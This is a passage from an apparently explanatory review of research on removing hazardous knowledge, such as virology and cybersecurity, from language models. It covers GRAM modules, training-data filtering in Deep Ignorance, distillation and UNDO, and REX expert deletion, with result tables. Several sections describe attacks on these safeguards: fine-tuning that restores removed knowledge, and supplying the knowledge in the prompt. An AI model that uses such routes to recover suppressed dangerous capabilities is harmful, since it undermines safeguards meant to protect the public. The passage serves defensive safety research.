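| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on the removed topics, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. The useful comparison is therefore between rows. GRAM's scores are very close to those of filtering in every column. MaxEnt's forgetting almost disappeared after retraining.

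The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters and more serious topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for specialised code. GRAM again came close to five separately filtered models, using a fifth of their training compute. Its four modules also worked in combination, so one training run provides 16 different combinations of knowledge.

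The LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM here, but they got worse when several were combined, and GRAM's modules did not. GRAM also did clearly better when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, with a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed topics, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

The retraining test was mild, using about 0.5 million tokens per topic, little more than a hundredth of the roughly 40 million included in training. In the Wikipedia experiment, even the fragile RMU model needed a tenth of the original biology text to recover fully. GRAM's resistance to this test shows that it is sturdier than MaxEnt, but not that relearning a topic would take as much training as learning it from scratch. Roland and colleagues describe the test as a model of an attacker with limited resources.

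They also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although only once each at the two largest. With the module off, the larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology than the smaller ones did. But the larger models were still better at the removed topics than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues note, and this absolute level matters more to someone worried about misuse.

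The work is preliminary. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out tasks, and nobody has tested how further training to follow instructions affects the modules.

### Leaving the text out altogether

If a developer doesn't want any version of the model to have the knowledge, the simplest course is to remove the relevant text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They replaced text related to dangerous biology with other text.

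Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model wrote. The strong version removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak version differed only in the final stage of training, where a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

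Both filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored at the level of guessing when they had to judge the answers without seeing a list of options. They did better with the options listed, perhaps because multiple-choice questions contain clues to the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on biology text of the kind they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models protected by the best existing methods applied after training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations when the topic comes up.

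These results are the strongest evidence that knowledge can be durably kept out of a model of reasonable size. However, even the unfiltered model answered only about 50% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, because the researchers stopped training at that point to save computation. Filtering therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model. Also, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models were trained on, so an attacker with a larger budget could presumably teach them the subject.

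Filtering also removes much harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, one such classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Flagging fewer documents would keep more useful biology text but could also let through more hazardous text.

No edit to the weights prevents a user from supplying the knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it, for example in a web search result. Circuit breaking helped against this, and it and filtering complemented each other. But none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in SGTM, since a model that can reason about biology in general can also reason about a text on biology.

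### The same outputs from different weights

Filtering and reserved weights both act before the knowledge spreads through the network. The English and Korean experiment in Lee, Foote and colleagues' *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, described at the beginning, shows why removing knowledge afterwards is much harder. A bilingual network and one with random weights both learned to copy the English-only oracle, but the bilingual network then learned Korean much faster.

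Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Here the loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single prediction is

Σ p(y) × log [p(y) / q(y)],

where p(y) is the probability that the oracle gives to token y, q(y) is the probability from the model in training, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is 0 only if the two models agree on every token. Suppose that just two tokens are possible and the oracle gives each of them 0.5. A model that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of about 0.02. Both networks brought theirs close to zero.

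Judged by outputs, ordinary unlearning can't do better than this. RMU and gradient ascent have to approximate an ignorant model's responses, while these networks could copy those of a real one. If behaviour determined how quickly a model relearns, both networks should have learned Korean at the same speed.

Since the two networks had the same design and imitated the same outputs, only their starting weights can explain the difference. A loss that depends only on outputs doesn't distinguish between them, so a developer who wants to remove knowledge has to change the weights in some way that such a loss doesn't require.

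The random network started with no knowledge of Korean, which suggests a way to remove an ability. A developer without an oracle could first suppress the unwanted ability in a finished model, then train a fresh network on that model's outputs. The fresh network would learn the model's visible behaviour without acquiring the suppressed ability. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so for them this method might add little cost.

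Training a new network takes a lot of computation, because it has to learn everything except the removed knowledge again. Lee, Foote and colleagues propose a compromise called UNDO, which blends the suppressed model's weights with random noise and then repairs the damage by distillation. Adding more noise leaves less of the old structure in place but makes the repair take longer. In tests on small language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO's most thorough setting made forgetting as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation. This is far more than RMU needs, and it suggests that durably removing knowledge from a finished model takes a large fraction of the computation used to train it.

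### Moving knowledge into removable parts after training

All these methods except distillation require the developer to name the topic before training. If the developer discovers a year later that the model knows too much about another subject, there will be no module to delete. The requirement is even harder to meet for behaviours. A tendency to mislead users, unlike knowledge of virology, doesn't come from a recognisable set of documents that a developer could collect.

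Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to avoid this by moving the knowledge within an already trained model. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. REX copies the experts that are used more for text on the hazardous topic than for other text, and weakens the originals. It then trains the copies on hazardous text and the other experts on general text, while training the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts. Finally, it deletes the copies and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

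The models have 26 to 35 billion parameters, making them larger than those in the other tests. Fine-tuning afterwards used 250 million tokens of general instructions, excluding life-sciences material. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copied experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
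| Deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU, then fine-tuned with the copies in place, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the result is much better than any ordinary unlearning method achieved after the same fine-tuning. That comparison covers only the methods that hadn't already ruined the model (seven for Qwen3.5 and five for each of the other models). But only the developer can follow the procedure in the last row, because it requires the experts that the public version lacks. The row above applies to a member of the public who downloads the reduced model and fine-tunes it.

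In that row, the accuracy of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to where the deletion alone had left it. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning reversed RMU's suppression but left the deletion intact. If so, moving the knowledge after training achieved a lasting removal of about a third of the knowledge behind these two models' above-chance accuracy, and RMU hid most of the rest. Gemma 4 recovered less accuracy than this explanation would predict.

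That is still better than RMU alone, after which the same fine-tuning restored accuracy to between 71.5% and 81.0%. But the test was gentle, because the fine-tuning text avoided biology. Jin and colleagues did not report retraining the reduced models on the hazardous material itself, which O'Brien and colleagues did with their models.
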